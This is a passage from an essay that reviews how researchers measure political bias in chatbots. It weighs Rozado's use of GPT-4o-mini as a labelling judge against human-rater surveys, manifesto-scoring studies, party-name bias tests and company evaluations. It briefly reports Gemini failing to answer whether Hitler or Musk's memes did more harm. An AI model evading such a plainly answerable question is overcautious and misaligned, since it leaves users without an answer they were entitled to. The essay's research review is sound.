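The judge could also have understated the lean. OpenAI's models leaned left in Rozado's tests, and people with firm political views often think of their own side as moderate. If GPT-4o-mini has the same bias, it will have labelled some mildly left-wing advice as centrist, and the true share of left-leaning advice is above 80%.

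In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues looked for this kind of blind spot. They gave 26 models three political questionnaires, then had the models rate 1,063 news articles on a seven-point scale from far left to far right. A model's own politics did not significantly predict its errors. But almost all the models fell in the same left-libertarian quarter of the Political Compass, so the study had almost no right-leaning judges for comparison. Rozado had a right-leaning model, Rightwing GPT, and could have asked it and Leftwing GPT to label the same recommendations to see how far they disagreed.

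### How well models label political text

In his summary of the European study, Rozado does not mention comparing the judge's labels with human ones. He justifies automated labelling by citing recent evidence that leading models perform about as well as human raters. In the American study, he checked his count of partisan phrases against outside ratings of news outlets but reported no similar check of GPT-4o-mini. He did notice occasional mistakes by a different judge, GPT-3.5, when he inspected how it had matched answers to the options in his political orientation tests.

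*ChatGPT-4 Outperforms Experts and Crowd Workers in Annotating Political Twitter Messages* (2023) is one example of research that supports AI labelling. GPT-4 was better than every individual expert and crowd worker at telling from a tweet which American party its author belonged to, and it was no more biased than the experts. That is impressive, but the tweeter's party is a matter of fact, and guessing it doesn't require locating the political centre.

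Benoit, De Marchi and colleagues (2025) set a task much closer to Rozado's in *Using Large Language Models to Analyze Political Texts Through Natural Language Understanding*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet summarise 235 party manifestos, in 21 languages, on six issues, and then score each summary from 1 to 7. On most issues, the average scores correlated at between 0.87 and 0.92 with the ratings of experts on each country. When the researchers split a panel of experts in half at random, the two halves' ratings typically correlated at around 0.90, so the models agreed with the experts about as closely as the experts agreed with each other.

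A high correlation doesn't show that the judge puts the centre in the right place, because a judge that put every party one point too far left would still rank them all correctly. But Benoit and colleagues also compared the distributions of the scores, and the models' scores closely matched the experts' on the economy, social policy, immigration and the EU. On the environment, the models rated the parties greener than the experts did. The researchers think this is because few parties promise in their manifestos to do less for the environment, whatever they intend. A chatbot that writes policy advice in the style of a manifesto may sound green for the same reason.

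This is the best evidence in Rozado's favour, but his method was cruder. Benoit and colleagues averaged up to 18 scores from three large models and described every point on the scale in words, whereas Rozado used one small model and three labels.

GPT-4o-mini has a poorer record. Chatterjee (2026), in *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?*, had it label American news articles as left, centre or right and compared its labels with those of experts at AllSides. It scored 50.07 on macro F1, a measure of accuracy on which 100 is perfect and random guesses among three equally common labels would score about 33. Fine-tuning on labelled articles raised the score to 72.48. News articles are probably harder to label than policy recommendations, since many reporters try to keep their opinions out of their work. Still, a score of 50 is low enough that Rozado should have checked the judge on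 his own material.

Chatterjee also tested whether a positive tone makes the judge label text as more left-wing, which would matter because chatbots are positive about nearly everything. GPT-4o-mini rated articles slightly further left when they were more positive about electoral politics, and the experts did not. But the effect was about 1.5% of the distance between two neighbouring labels, far too small to explain Rozado's result.

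In *LLMs left, right, and center* (2024), GPT-4 rated news websites from their addresses alone. Its ratings were slightly further left than those of Media Bias/Fact Check, a ratings organisation, and it tended to avoid rating the sites that the organisation considered centrist. If GPT-4o-mini avoids the centre in the same way, it may have labelled some balanced answers as left-leaning. (GPT-4 declined to rate about two-thirds of the sites, so this is thin evidence.)

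Human checks of AI judges on chatbot answers are fairly rare. For *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), three people rated 100 answers on a scale from extreme left to extreme right, and their average ratings correlated at 0.626 with those of a panel of three AI judges. The researchers deliberately chose the kind of answer on which the judges agreed least. A judge with that record can get the general direction right but misplace many individual answers. Those errors matter less for an average over 14,400 recommendations than for a claim about one model's views on one topic.

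### Whether party names sway the judge

An AI judge's verdict may also depend on who a text is about. In *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024) took 200 statements about immigration from Austrian manifestos, such as "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy." They had four models classify five versions of each statement as positive, negative or neutral about immigration. One version named no party, and the others attributed the statement to the Greens, the centre-left Social Democrats, the centre-right People's Party or the far-right Freedom Party.

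Naming the Greens made a "positive" label 13.9 percentage points more likely, while naming the Freedom Party made it 15.9 points less likely. In an earlier experiment with the same statements, only these two party names had affected human coders' labels. The names of the two mainstream parties also affected the models' labels, though less strongly. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-4o's agreement with the human coders was 0.68 for statements attributed to the Social Democrats and 0.37 for those attributed to the Freedom Party.

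This is a problem for a test supposed to measure only what the text says, though it isn't necessarily a mistake. When the Freedom Party promises an "objective" immigration policy, it probably means fewer immigrants, and a well-informed reader would take that into account.

The 80% figure is fairly safe from this problem, because a recommendation on housing or energy need not name a party. The sentiment scores are more vulnerable, since every text in that test is about a named leader, party or ideology. If GPT-4o-mini favours left-wing names, as the models tested by Elbouanani and colleagues did, its labels would show a sentiment gap even if the chatbots had described both sides in the same words. The small gap for leaders suggests that names alone don't change its labels much, though party names may have stronger political associations than the names of little-known prime ministers.

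Benoit and colleagues found much less cause for concern. Just under half of their manifesto summaries contained party names or abbreviations. When they removed these and had GPT-4o score the summaries again, the new scores correlated at 0.99 with the old ones. Vallejo Vera and Driggers also tested GPT-4o, so the difference probably comes from the texts. A party's name adds much more information to a single vague sentence than to a summary of 300 to 400 words. The chatbots Rozado tested could also give long answers.

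Rozado could have settled the matter by hiding the names. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of how models treat countries in international conflicts, hid country names and found only a minor effect. It also had a second AI judge from another company score every pair of answers, and two people assess 50 pairs without seeing the judges' scores. The main judge was a Claude model, and the study tested no other Anthropic model. In Rozado's American study, by contrast, at least three of the models whose answers GPT-4o-mini labelled came from OpenAI, the company that made it.

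### What human raters and political records show

Rozado's American study includes a comparison with speeches in Congress, which needs no AI judge but still involves human choices. Rozado dropped any phrase that was not among the 200,000 most common in a sample of *New York Times* articles. He wanted to exclude congressional jargon, but this filter may also have removed some phrases that conservatives like and a liberal newspaper seldom uses.

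The best replacement for the AI judge is a large number of people. Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. They asked 10,007 Americans to compare the answers, which produced 180,126 judgements. The questions covered subjects such as school vouchers, transgender rights and the death penalty, where people can agree on the facts and still disagree about what to do.

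*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a left-wing slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven of the eight. The raters' politics therefore affected how much slant they saw but rarely its direction. You would expect roughly the same pattern from AI judges that place the political centre at different points.

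In the same study, the researchers also found that models were poor at predicting whether people would see another model's answer as biased. Hall told Harrison, "You can't use an AI to predict user perceptions accurately right now." So the study supports Rozado's finding but casts doubt on how he reached it. Its raters were all American and its questions were about American politics, so it can't show where a British reader would put the centre. An answer that people perceive as slanted may also be accurate, although the researchers chose questions of values partly to avoid this problem.

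Human raters also disagreed with Rozado about which models lean most. In his combined ranking of 20 conversational models, which averaged four kinds of test, xAI's Grok was the second least biased and two versions of Google's Gemini were the most biased. The American raters saw the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, followed by xAI's, and the least in Google's. Harrison reports that Google's and DeepSeek's models were on average statistically indistinguishable from neutral. The two studies may have used different versions of Grok and Gemini, but a reversal this large suggests that bias rankings depend heavily on the test. Rozado was unsure what ranking a different mix of methods would produce.

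The lean was also easy to reduce. When Westwood, Grimmer and Hall told the models to take a neutral stance, people saw less slant in the answers and trusted them more. Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models. The neutral answers used words such as "complex" and "balance" more often, and Google's answer on the death penalty included strong arguments from both sides. In his template, Rozado asked for policy improvements but not for balance, so his figures reflect what the models did by default.

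European tests have mostly measured models against the positions of real parties. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* found the models "left-leaning or centrist", which is consistent with the direction of Rozado's main finding but milder.

In Germany, Anna Kruspe and Buket Kurtulus had ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek fill in the Wahl-O-Mat, a popular online quiz that matches voters to parties, for the 2025 federal election. They put each of its 38 statements to the models 100 times in German and English. SCE, an entrepreneurship centre in Munich, reported that all three models came out mainly centre-left and agreed especially often with the Greens. The parties had stated their own positions on the same statements, so no AI model had to decide what counted as left. But the models had to choose from fixed answers, the format Rozado had abandoned.

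Researchers at the University of Copenhagen (2026) used statements from Danish quizzes for the 2022 and 2026 elections and concluded that chatbots are biased and should not give political advice. They scored economic policy separately from questions of freedom and authority. A single left-right label hides this distinction, which matters a great deal in Denmark, where the Social Democrats combine a generous welfare state with a strict immigration policy. Any of the three labels available to Rozado's judge (left, right or centrist) would misdescribe that programme.

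Measuring economic and social views separately also has limits. Sakhawat and colleagues found that three questionnaires agreed closely on models' economic views, with correlations above 0.9. But the Political Compass's social scale, which is meant to run from libertarian to authoritarian, had almost no correlation with another test's measure of authority and was much more closely related to cultural progressivism. "Left-leaning" is therefore a clearer description of a model's advice on tax than of its advice on policing or free speech.

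### Newer models and the companies' own tests

A year after Rozado's report, most major chatbots still leaned left, but no longer all of them. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall repeated their survey with models released by late summer 2025. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall reported that people rated all the major models except Gemini as noticeably left-leaning, and that Grok leaned furthest left, although Elon Musk had promised to make it politically neutral. Even Democrats saw a left-wing slant in three of the five models. When the *Washington Post* tested chatbots in June 2026, ChatGPT again leaned left, while Gemini usually gave both sides.

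Gemini's results suggest that training on internet text does not inevitably produce a left-wing slant. But caution can also lead to bad answers, as in February 2024, when Gemini did not answer whether Hitler or Elon Musk's memes had done more harm to society. Google quickly fixed the problem.

OpenAI and Anthropic both published evaluations of political bias in late 2025. OpenAI distinguished five kinds of bias, while Anthropic measured what it called even-handedness and released its test publicly. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it also reported how often the model refused political requests and how well it presented opposing views. It is better to measure these things than whether an answer leans left, because a chatbot can help a socialist and a conservative equally well without placing either on a left-right scale.

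But *AI's Political Architecture* criticises both companies for using their own models as judges. Hall argues that a model may not detect a bias it shares, and that the public is unlikely to trust a company that grades its own work. The first objection also applies to Rozado, but the second applies less because he had no chatbot to sell.

Hall would prefer to let the public decide, but large surveys are too expensive to run every time a company releases a model. In his interview with Harrison, he suggested that companies regularly survey small groups of users and train AI judges on their ratings, which for British chatbots would need to come from British users.
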